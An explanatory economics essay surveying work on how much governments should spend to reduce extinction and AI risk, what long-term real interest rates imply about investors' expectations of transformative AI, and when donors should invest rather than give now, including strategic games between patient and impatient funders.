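Shulman and Thornley use "longtermists" to mean people particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on this view would have to impose extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject these sacrifices. They recommend that longtermists ask governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

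They expect this to achieve almost as much, because the best ways to prevent extinction also save many people alive today. Further measures against the same danger also tend to achieve less than the first. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If a government first halves either probability, it removes half a percentage point of risk. Halving the other probability then removes only a quarter of a percentage point.

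Longtermism would add spending on things that do little for people today, mainly refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much to pay for these. At $5 per American, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion, which they consider enough for extensive refuges. Public support might grow. In a survey they cite, the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

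### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Adopting every policy that passes its own cost-benefit test may be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, illustrate this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date, each halving consumption. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 40% of their consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent one of them, but only 60% to prevent both. If each costs 35% to prevent, either one is worth preventing on its own. But preventing the first makes the future richer, so people would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, and they should therefore prevent only one.

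Tackling the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, people do best by preventing two smaller catastrophes and accepting the largest. They apply their method to seven real dangers, using rough figures. Preventing a severe viral epidemic would cost 2% of consumption for ever and be worth about 16%, while preventing a climate catastrophe would cost 4% and be worth 4.8%. With γ = 2, society should prevent five of the seven and accept climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ = 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, and accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

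Spending on one danger leaves less for others, but this matters only when the total cost is large. Shulman and Thornley's policies would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, which would hardly reduce what people could spend on other dangers, whereas spending 16% of GDP on AI risk alone would reduce it substantially.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, people survive each catastrophe, and a second danger makes preventing the first more valuable because the second would make people in the future poorer. But a second extinction risk makes preventing the first less valuable, because people may not survive to benefit. Protection against one extinction risk therefore makes protection against the other more valuable. If two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of ending humanity, removing one raises the chance of survival by 9 points, from 81% to 90%, and removing the other then adds 10 points.

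### What does a dollar of prevention buy?

No one has measured how much safety a dollar buys, and every budget above depends on it. At the best level of spending,

total spending per person = e × risk × value of a life,

where e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that e is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1% and $10 million per life, the formula gives $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole United States over the entire period. If e were 0.1, the budget would be ten times as large. Lashkari puts question marks beside the 0.01, and Jones acknowledges that his short calculation is incomplete without an estimate of effectiveness.

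Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much risk spending can remove. They assume that $400 billion would remove at least 0.1 percentage points of risk, while in Jones's baseline case the same amount of American spending would remove less than 0.005 points. They choose the most promising policies first, which could explain part of the difference. In Jones's formula, the first dollar spent is only about 40% more effective than the average dollar would be if a full year's GDP were spent. If the best opportunities are much better than that, a budget of a few billion dollars could be worthwhile even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

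More money could also do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) pointed out that many people trying to make AI safer accuse one another of increasing the danger. The commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year would make things worse overall. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Safety measures could therefore reduce AI's benefits. Jones leaves out this loss by assuming that safety measures don't affect future income.

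Asteroid defence offers a comparison with a better-understood technology. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, guesses that American efforts have halved the risk of an impact that destroys all or much of the country, at a total cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years, that is about $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of the value per life Jones uses.

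Chevalier takes this as a sign that governments spend far less on preventing extinction than Jones's method recommends. That follows only if further spending would have saved lives at a similar cost. She suggests that voters may struggle to judge small probabilities, countries may rely on others to pay, or people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

### How much do governments spend now?

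Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million worldwide in 2020. The AI industry has grown enormously since then, so spending is probably higher now. Shulman and Thornley also report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the most extreme threats. Chevalier puts American spending on asteroid defence at about $300 million in 2025.

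In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari puts American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP. In his August 2025 slides, Jones described $100 billion as easy to justify. Even that is a thousand times Shulman and Thornley's upper figure for current spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending 1% of GDP on AI safety for ten years would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, roughly three times the reduction in Jones's baseline case.

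Shulman and Thornley themselves allow much less for AI, up to $10 billion over a decade. On their most cautious assumptions, this spending would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, since each company has a reason to keep racing whatever its rivals do. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

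## What do interest rates say about expected AI growth or catastrophe?

Surveys of AI researchers are one source of estimates for the danger from AI. Bond prices are another possible source, because investors who misjudge the future lose money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed a test based on long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at every task, and EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices reflect what investors know.)

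People save so that they can spend more later. If they expect AI to make them much richer anyway, they have less reason to save, and if they expect it to kill them, they have none. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates should rise. The Ramsey rule with a hazard rate shows by how much:

r = ρ + δ + γg.

With pure time preference of 1%, γ = 1, expected growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors come to expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%, and a catastrophe hazard rate of 1% a year raises it to 12%. Growth of 2% and a hazard rate of 9% would also produce 12%, so we cannot infer investors' expectations from the rate alone.

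Stock prices are harder to interpret. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits, and extinction would eliminate them.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their essay. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were radically underestimating how soon it would arrive.

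They became more cautious when they turned the essay into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which concludes only that watching real rates is a promising way to forecast AI. It also acknowledges that greater uncertainty about future income could lower rates, because people save more as a precaution. The June 2026 version keeps both the main argument and this exception, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

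### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Earlier studies found that growth and real rates were only weakly related, or even that rates were lower when growth was higher. Chow and colleagues think these studies mixed up short and long periods. When a central bank raises interest rates, the economy slows, so high rates and low growth go together for a few years. They argue that over decades, expected growth determines real rates.

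They also criticise the usual practice of estimating expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. American prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September 2023, but professional forecasters expected them to rise by only 2.7% over the next year. Using past inflation would have understated the real interest rate by one percentage point.

Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on these bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of separate periods. The American series begins in 1999 and the comparison ends in 2022, so all its 20-year periods cover nearly the same years.

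Chow and colleagues used a larger dataset of professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries over about 30 years. They estimated real interest rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields and adjusting for the risk that governments would default. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and they rose when forecasters raised their expectations. To check that growth expectations were the cause, the researchers also used unexpected changes in patenting, and again found that better growth prospects raised real rates.

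The size of the effect depends on γ. For values in the range that Chow and colleagues consider usual, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by 0.5 to 5 points. An increase in expected growth from 2% to 10% could add 4 to 40 points. To limit the influence of crises, they exclude from their main regressions cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so applying the results to AI means extrapolating to changes many times larger.

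The evidence on mortality comes from earlier studies showing that people's risk of death affects how much they save. Extinction risk could have a stronger effect than ordinary mortality risk, because people who expect only their own death may still save for their children.

### What chance of AI could a low rate hide?

The example above assumes that investors are sure what will happen. If they think transformative AI is merely possible, long-term rates should rise much less. A bond is most valuable to its owner if transformative AI never arrives, and that possibility keeps the bond's price higher today.

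Suppose there is a probability p that, by the time a bond pays out in T years, people will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worthless to them. If nothing else changes, the bond loses a fraction p of its value, and its yearly yield rises by

−log(1 − p)/T.

This is the largest effect that a given probability can have, because even very rich people would get some value from the dollar.

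| Probability that the dollar will be worthless when the bond pays out | Largest rise in a 10-year real rate | Largest rise in a 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Investors could thus believe in a 20% chance of radical change within 30 years while the 30-year rate rose by less than one percentage point. A rise that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other influences. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the underlying real rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. Low long-term rates are good evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain, but weak evidence that they give it no chance.

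### Could investors be wrong?

Investors may also not have thought the possibility through, and those who have may find it hard to profit. Someone who expects real rates to rise can borrow a long-term bond, sell it, and hope to buy it back more cheaply. For a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a rise in the real yield from 2% to 4% lowers the price by about 45%. If other investors change their minds only when the bond has ten years left, the same rise lowers the price by just 18%.

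A bet on catastrophe pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. People who expect extinction could instead borrow and spend now, but lenders limit how much they can borrow, and they would have to repay the debt if they were wrong. A successful bet on rapid growth pays most when everyone is already rich, so the winnings are worth less to the investor.

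Chow and colleagues point out that interest rates will reflect the prospect of transformative AI as long as investors in financial markets foresee it, even if ordinary households do not. But some investors seem to expect much more from AI than long-term rates suggest. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes AI companies as spending as if a boom were coming, and summarises a model in which the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of the economy. Interest rates rise only moderately in that model because people save heavily in case the boom does not happen.

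Faster growth might also do little to reduce the value of an extra dollar. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that "economic growth" is not one thing. This matters partly because, as Trammell points out, people may still want to save, however rich they become, if AI keeps creating new products they badly want. Chow and colleagues accept that growth would not raise real rates in such a world, but extinction risk still would.

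### Saving for a share of the machines

The standard argument assumes that everyone benefits from growth. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca of New York University assumes instead that AI takes over all work on the day it arrives, and that the wages for that work go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this income depends on how much capital it owns that day. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of the income.

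People therefore compete to accumulate capital before AI arrives. Since the households in the model are identical and save the same amount, they all give up consumption without any of them gaining a larger share.

In Maresca's model, more saving raises interest rates because owning capital secures a share of AI income, while owning bonds does not. If bonds paid no more than capital's ordinary return, everyone would try to borrow without limit to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise well above that return. The ordinary return falls as people accumulate more capital.

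Maresca assumes logarithmic utility and growth that jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. He takes the arrival date from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, and the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Predicted real rate before AI arrives | 1-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, no competition for AI income | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra's forecast, shares proportional to capital | 9.9% | 12.2% |
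| Metaculus forecast, no competition for AI income | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus forecast, shares proportional to capital | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Households in the baseline case initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The increase in interest rates also depends on treating bonds differently from capital. If bonds also gave their holders a share of AI income, they would earn the same return as capital, and the extra saving would lower both returns. An investor who expects to sell government bonds and buy shares in AI companies just before the change might well see little difference between the bonds and the shares.

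Maresca later built a model with nearly the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

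The difference comes from who buys the bonds. Suppose workers expect AI to reduce their consumption by 1% a year while the owners of AI get much richer. With pure time preference of 1% and γ = 1, workers are willing to lend at a real rate of zero. The owners would want to borrow at that rate, which would push it up. The rate stays at zero only if something keeps them from borrowing enough to raise it, such as a limit on borrowing against uncertain future profits.

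Inequality weakens the link between growth and interest rates, but extinction would kill people regardless of their wealth. If investors expected both great inequality and some risk of extinction, their effects on rates could partly cancel out.

### What happens when companies release new models?

Andrews and Farboodi examined how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than whether rates are high or low. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term American bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

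Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases. Yields fell clearly around those 17, but not around the other 13. If AI news mainly raised expectations of shared growth or extinction, yields should have risen after the good news.

The results could still be a coincidence, since much else happened in those three years. Andrews and Farboodi compared the 30 release dates with randomly chosen dates from the same years. The random dates showed a drop in yields this large less than 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time over a window of 30. The declines also began 10 to 15 days before the releases, perhaps because outsiders often had early access to the models.

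Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered investors' expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that probability would have fallen by nearly 3 points, so it would have had to start at 3% or more. Such a high probability is hard to reconcile with the low long-term rates of January 2023.

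Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions and consider other explanations, including Maresca's unequal gains and the possibility that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain in safe bonds. But neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia's share price rose consistently around the releases, which makes an explanation based on stock market gains less convincing.

AI might also make government debt safer by increasing future tax revenue. The investment company PIMCO thinks that better public finances and precautionary saving could keep rates down for some time, even if AI eventually raises growth. But if investors had become more confident in the government's finances around the releases, the cost of insuring against an American default would probably have fallen, and it hardly changed.

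### What else moves real rates in 2026?

In late 2023, Chow and colleagues put real rates in advanced economies at around 2%, whereas their formula gives 31% for growth of 30%. Market real rates had risen sharply by 2025, as Rachel notes, but in spring 2026 rates still showed no sign of an expected growth explosion. The Mercatus Center interviewed Halperin that March, partly about why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not yet appeared in interest rates.

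Central banks have more influence on short-term rates than on long-term ones. According to *Progress and peril*, a 2026 report from the Bank for International Settlements, most central banks had lowered their rates close to neutral, the level that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and many had left them unchanged since late 2025.

Government deficits push long-term rates up because governments have to persuade lenders to buy more bonds. AI investment can do the same by increasing companies' demand for funds. By some estimates in the BIS report, it added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. The economics newsletter The Overshoot describes a similar effect in the 1990s, when expectations about new technology increased the demand for investment. Real rates could therefore rise during an AI investment boom even if AI never led to explosive growth or catastrophe.

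AI could also affect government deficits. Countries that grow faster would collect more tax, but those that adopt AI slowly could face higher global interest rates without the extra revenue. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that this could happen to Europe.

*Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* uses growth forecasts and asset prices from many countries to separate changes in real rates into changes in expected growth, risk and "pure discounting". This method could show whether investors were starting to expect faster growth from AI. Fear of extinction would be harder to identify, because it affects interest rates in the same way as greater impatience.

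## When does it do more good to invest than to give now?

The impatience that raises interest rates also gives patient donors a reason to wait. A donor who invests a gift for t years at a return of r can give e^(rt) times as much at the end. But doing good may become more expensive in the meantime. If the cost of achieving a given amount of good rises at a rate c, then

good done by waiting t years/good done by giving now = e^((r − c)t),

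so waiting is better as long as r is greater than c.

For gifts of cash, c depends on how fast the recipients are getting richer. As in the Ramsey rule, an extra dollar becomes less valuable to them at a rate of γg a year. With a return of 5%, growth of 2% and γ = 1.5, the cost of doing good rises by 3% a year, so the good an invested gift can do grows by 2% a year. After 50 years, the gift does 2.7 times as much good as it would today.

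Trammell attributes this gain to the impatience of other investors. By the same rule, r − γg equals ρ + δ, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference and δ is the hazard rate of extinction. A patient donor faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else, so only ρ is a real gain. If δ is 0.1%, ρ accounts for 1.9 of the 2 percentage points.

Some of the 5% may also be a reward for systematic risk, since shares tend to lose value in recessions. If a safe bond returned 2% after inflation, waiting would lose 1% a year in the same example.

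### Gifts to the very poor

The people many donors most want to help are much poorer than the average investor, and their incomes may grow at a different rate. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares income at the 10th percentile of the world's population, which grew by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, with global shares, which returned about 5.2% a year over the last 125. With γ = 1, the gain from waiting is about 2.6% a year. The charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses a γ of 1.59, which reduces the gain to about 1%, and with γ = 2 there is no gain.

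These figures assume that the gift is small compared with the recipients' incomes. With γ above 1, there is a best time to give, because a fund that keeps growing faster than incomes eventually becomes so large that its last dollars do little good. With γ = 1.59, the best time for a single payout is when the fund nearly equals the recipients' annual income. A fund that starts at 1% of their annual income would take about 175 years to reach that point.

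The cost of helping the poorest could also rise faster than investments grow. Trammell argues that this cannot make waiting worse forever, because a donor could always help ordinary investors instead, and the cost of helping them rises more slowly than r. The argument is sound, but waiting may remain worse for a very long time. Suppose that a dollar now does 50 times as much good for the poorest as for an ordinary investor, and that the cost of helping the poorest rises by 7% a year. With the other numbers from the first example, a donor who waits loses 2% a year for almost a century, until a dollar does equal good for either group. Recovering the loss then takes almost another century.

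### How much should a fund spend each year?

If waiting always gained 2% a year, the donor would never give anything away. In practice, the gain shrinks as a fund grows, because extra spending on a cause does less and less good. Suppose one donor is the only funder of a cause, and let γ measure these diminishing returns, as it earlier measured the falling value of extra consumption.

Under the best plan, the donor cannot do more good by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar grows by r if the donor keeps it for a year, but the donor discounts the good it does by ρ + δ. The good done by an extra dollar must therefore fall by r − ρ − δ a year, which happens when spending grows at (r − ρ − δ)/γ. A fund that spends a constant share s of its assets grows at r − s, and so does its spending. Setting these growth rates equal gives

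s = r − (r − ρ − δ)/γ.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives an equivalent formula and credits the result to Ramsey and the formulation to Trammell. Robert Merton showed in 1969 that the best spending rate can still be constant when returns vary randomly, as Satchell and Thorp (2008) explain in a paper on endowments.

The table shows the best plan for a fund of $1 billion with a return of 5% and ρ + δ of 0.5%.

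| γ | Share to spend each year | Yearly spending at the start | Yearly spending after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No best plan | – | – |
| 1 | 0.5% | $5 million | $450 million |
| 1.5 | 2% | $20 million | $402 million |
| 2 | 2.75% | $27.5 million | $261 million |
| 3 | 3.5% | $35 million | $157 million |

With γ = 0.8, the donor can always do better by waiting another year. A fund that grows by 5% can do 1% more good, while discounting takes away only 0.5%.

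The formula assumes that the cause will stay as important as it is today. If the good done by any given level of spending falls by a further 3% a year, the donor should add 3% to ρ + δ. With γ = 1, the best spending rate then rises from 0.5% to 3.5%. So even a donor with good reason to invest may need to spend a substantial amount every year.

### Losing everything or losing a little each year

The risk of losing a whole fund affects the spending rate differently from a steady loss of assets. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing the whole fund, perhaps because a government seizes it or its managers abandon the donor's aims, the donor should add 1% to ρ + δ, since such a loss ends the fund's work just as extinction would. If the fund instead loses 1% of its assets every year, for example to fees, the return falls from 5% to 4%.

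| Best share to spend each year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 1% yearly chance of losing everything | 1.5% | 3.25% |
| Steady loss of 1% a year | 0.5% | 2.25% |

With γ = 1, a steady loss leaves the spending rate unchanged because two effects cancel out. The loss reduces the return from waiting, which favors spending sooner, but it also leaves the fund with less to spend later, which makes each later dollar more valuable. With γ = 2, the second effect is stronger, so the donor should spend a smaller share.

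A participant in the discussion of *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggested treating a 1% yearly chance of loss as a cut in the return from 5.2% to 4.2%. That gives the right answer for a donor choosing when to make one small gift, but a large fund with γ = 1 that did the same would spend only a third of what it should.

### From positive returns to impatience

Before Trammell, the economist Robin Hanson also argued for waiting, but on different grounds. According to Scott Alexander's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013), Hanson claimed at a public event in April 2013 that investments had grown faster than the economy for 3,000 years. He argued that the benefits of a gift made today would grow only as fast as the economy, so the donor should invest.

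Soon afterwards, in *If More Now, Less Later*, Hanson decided that his condition had been too strict. He argued that if people will need help just as badly in the future, any positive return is enough. People who save must expect another dollar of savings to help them more than a dollar spent today, even on medicine or training with lasting benefits. A donor can therefore help them more by saving for them than by giving now.

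This goes too far, because recipients who can save as much as they like will stop when another dollar saved is worth as much to them as another dollar spent. By their own standards, they gain nothing if a donor waits. The donor sees a gain from waiting only by giving the recipients' future welfare more weight than they do, which is why Trammell's condition depends on pure time preference. Hanson himself accepted that a donor might do better to help now if the recipients are borrowing at a higher rate than the donor can earn.

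In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) modelled the choice between investing and giving now, allowing the return, the discount rate and the cost of doing good to change over time. He concluded that, under standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Part of his argument concerns how less patient donors respond.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who receive cash today could invest it themselves. If they choose to spend it, a donor who invests on their behalf seems to be overruling them. This objection is strong when the donor wants to help people alive now, but weaker when the later gifts would go to people not yet born, who cannot borrow against them.

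### Does good done early compound faster?

Some donors give now because they expect the benefits to compound. Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, reports that GiveWell's staff were mostly giving that year instead of saving, and that one cited this reason. The early returns can be very high. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, cites studies that found annual returns of 7 to 48% on iron roofs for poor households and 30 to 39% on cash given without conditions.

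Paul Christiano (2013), in *Giving now vs. later*, argued that such returns cannot last. A family with a new roof may earn more, but it will not put all the extra income into equally productive investments. It buys things from other people, who buy things from others, and the benefits gradually spread through the economy. Eventually they grow only as fast as the economy itself. If a donor gives in year t, the benefit at some distant date T is proportional to

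e^(rt) × M(t) × e^(G(T − t)),

where G is the growth rate of the world economy and M is the multiplier from the period of unusually high returns. If the benefits grow 5 percentage points faster than the economy for 15 years, M is about 2.

A donor who waits a year still gets the multiplier, M, but gains a year of investment returns at rate r and loses a year of ordinary economic growth at rate G. Giving now is therefore better only if M is falling by more than r − G a year. With a return of 5%, economic growth of 3% and a constant M, waiting ten years produces 22% more benefit at the distant date.

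A reader of *Giving now vs later* objected that the world economy grows by about 3% a year, while real interest rates are at most 1 or 2% and sometimes negative. At those rates, investing to give later does less good than giving now. Christiano had in mind a return of about 5% on shares, so his argument also requires the donor to accept the risk of holding shares.

Christiano's test suits a donor who wants the world to have more resources at some distant date, whoever owns them. The test for cash gifts, which compares r with γg, is for a donor who cares how much the recipients benefit when they get the money.

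Hanson applied similar reasoning to the side effects of giving, such as inspiring other donors. In *Multiplier Isn't Reason Not To Wait*, he noted that $1 invested at 7% interest becomes $2 in a decade. If the side effects work the same way then as now, the $2 will inspire twice as much giving as $1 given today. He allowed that the present might be special, but thought donors should be suspicious of claims that it is.

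Fundraising is a partial exception because the money it brings in can pay for more fundraising. MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. By its lowest estimate, each dollar it received led to $6 in donations to the charities it recommended, and some of the money it raised came back to the organisation. While such opportunities last, money given early can grow faster than money invested. *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later* makes a similar case for recruiting donors.

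80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration* takes the argument further, suggesting that people who spend the next two years persuading others to become effective altruists may do more good in those years than in the rest of their lives. *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* replies that social movements rise and fall, so early recruitment may only bring the peak forward. For example, if a movement grows by 20% a year until it reaches a fixed maximum size, doubling its membership today gets it there less than four years sooner.

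### Will the best opportunities disappear?

Hanson agreed that donors should give now if they expect to run out of people who badly need help. His opponent at the 2013 event, GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld, thought this was already happening. According to *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, he said that vaccinating children had been the best use of charitable money in the 1960s, but that 80% of children now received vaccines and the rest were very hard to reach.

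Smallpox shows how much a donor could lose by waiting. MacAskill puts the cost of eradicating it at $1.6 billion in today's money, or at most $27 per life saved. Malaria bednets cost about $3,500 per life saved. A donor who had invested the money instead and bought bednets 40 years later would have needed a return of about 13% a year after inflation to save as many lives. American shares returned about 7% a year over the past century. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, so most causes probably don't become more expensive this quickly.

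Other donors can also use up good opportunities while a philanthropist waits. MacAskill reports that American charitable giving rose from $75 billion in 1975 to $410 billion in 2017 after inflation, or about 4% a year. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, that growth lowers it by about 4% a year, which offsets most of a 5% investment return.

New giving opportunities also appear over time. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that in 2015 GiveWell recommended three charities that it considered 5 to 10 times as effective as giving cash. By 2018 it recommended seven, which it considered 5 to 15 times as effective. Three years is too short to establish a trend, and better research may explain the increase.

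Waiting can make sense even if opportunities get worse on average. MacAskill calls one such strategy "watch then pounce". Suppose the best opportunity today has a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one with a value of 2 will appear. Otherwise, the best available opportunity becomes 20% less valuable. After seven years, the chance that a new opportunity has appeared is 52%, so waiting for it has an expected value of 1.04, slightly more than giving now. MacAskill leaves out what the donor could still achieve if nothing new appeared. With that included, waiting five years is enough to do better than giving now. But if the yearly chance were only 2%, the donor would have to wait about 35 years to break even, before counting investment returns or the risk of losing the fund.

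A donor who waits may also learn where money does the most good. Christiano considered this *The best reason to give later*, and MacAskill suspects that it can matter more than investment returns. At 5%, a fund becomes 4.3 times as large in 30 years. A donor who had been funding typical American life-saving programmes, at about $7 million per life, could save 2,000 times as many lives by learning about bednets and funding those instead. Few donors have that much left to learn, and waiting does not always produce the knowledge they need. Sometimes they have to fund research, or a new charity that can test an untried idea.

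## What happens when patient and impatient donors fund the same cause?

Most causes have several funders, and when one donor saves, the others may change what they spend. Suppose two donors each have one unit of money for the same cause, to spend this year or next. Each year's benefit is logarithmic in that year's total spending, and savings earn no interest. The patient donor weights both years equally, while the impatient donor gives next year half the weight of this one. The patient donor would like total spending to be 1 this year and 1 next year, and the impatient donor would like 1.33 and 0.67.

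If the patient donor spends half a unit each year, the impatient donor spends 0.83 this year and 0.17 next year, and gets the totals they wanted. If the patient donor saves everything this year, the impatient donor can bring forward only their own money. They spend all of it this year and the patient donor spends theirs next year, so the totals are 1 and 1, which is the patient donor's ideal outcome. By the patient donor's standards, spending evenly would be as bad as losing a ninth of their money.

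*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) extends this reasoning to donors who can spend at any time over an unlimited future.

### Why a small difference produces a sharp split

Trammell's two donors have fixed budgets, earn the same return and care only about total spending on the cause, whoever pays. They differ only in their discount rates, which both know. In the examples below, the impatient donor's rate is 2% and the patient donor's is 1%. The parameter γ, which again measures diminishing returns to spending, is 1 unless stated otherwise. When γ is 1, each donor, if they were the cause's only funder, would spend a percentage of their fund every year equal to their discount rate.

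Suppose both donors are paying now and both plan to pay in 20 years. If the patient donor is content with how total spending is split between the two dates, the impatient donor must want more spent now, and will spend some of their later money early. The patient donor responds by saving more for later. This continues until one of them has no money left to move between the dates. The impatient donor therefore pays for everything up to a certain date, and the patient donor pays for everything after it.

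If both donors fix their plans in advance, the patient donor takes over after

log(1 + F)/s years,

where s is the share of their fund that the impatient donor would spend each year if they were alone. F is what the impatient donor would spend in the first year if they were alone, divided by what the patient donor would spend. With equal funds, F is 2 and the patient donor waits 55 years.

The split is just as sharp when the donors are almost equally patient. With rates of 2% and 1.9%, the patient donor still gives nothing for 36 years. If both had a rate of 2%, each could spend 2% a year. Total spending would be almost the same in both cases for decades, so a tiny difference in patience mainly changes who pays. By contrast, when households buy things for themselves, one that is slightly more patient saves slightly more.

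### The advantage of spending first

Real donors can seldom commit to a spending plan for decades. In the main version of Trammell's model, donors watch each other's spending and can revise their plans at any time. He looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each donor's plan is the best response to the other's from every point they could reach. This rules out threats that a donor would not want to carry out.

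The impatient donor benefits because the patient donor will step in once the impatient donor's money is gone, rather than leave the cause unfunded. Knowing this, the impatient donor spends faster than they otherwise would. If the two have equal funds, the impatient donor runs out after 40 years instead of 55, and total spending drops by 39% on the day the patient donor takes over. The patient donor might threaten to wait until year 55, but in year 40 they would rather start paying.

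This game has many equilibria. Trammell focuses on the split because it's the only equilibrium that also emerges from games with a fixed end date as that date moves further away. It's also the only one in which the donors would divide the future this way from every point they could reach. Spending follows the same path as if the impatient donor had committed to a plan first and the patient donor then responded.

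Both donors would prefer to avoid the sudden drop. But if the impatient donor held some money back for the years just after it, the patient donor would postpone some spending. Trammell proves that the donors can sustain any outcome they both prefer to the split if each expects the other to return to the split as soon as either breaks the agreement. With equal funds, one such agreement is for each donor to spend their own preferred share every year, 1% for the patient donor and 2% for the impatient one. The gains are modest, worth about as much as 2% more total spending every year to the patient donor and 3% more to the impatient one.

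Reaching an agreement may be harder than keeping it. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of four contributed to a shared fund over ten minutes. Coordination problems were widespread when participants could change their contributions at any moment, but largely disappeared once they could communicate freely. The experiment measured how much people gave and did not involve differences in patience.

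### Binding promises and borrowing limits

A patient donor who can make a binding promise does much better. In the two-year example, suppose the impatient donor has three units instead of one. The impatient donor can then get their preferred totals, 2.67 this year and 1.33 next year, whether the patient donor saves everything or spends evenly, so the patient donor gains nothing by saving. Now suppose the patient donor promises to match whatever the impatient donor gives next year, up to one unit, and to spend nothing else on the cause. The impatient donor then does best by saving one unit, and the totals are 2 in each year, which is what the patient donor wanted.

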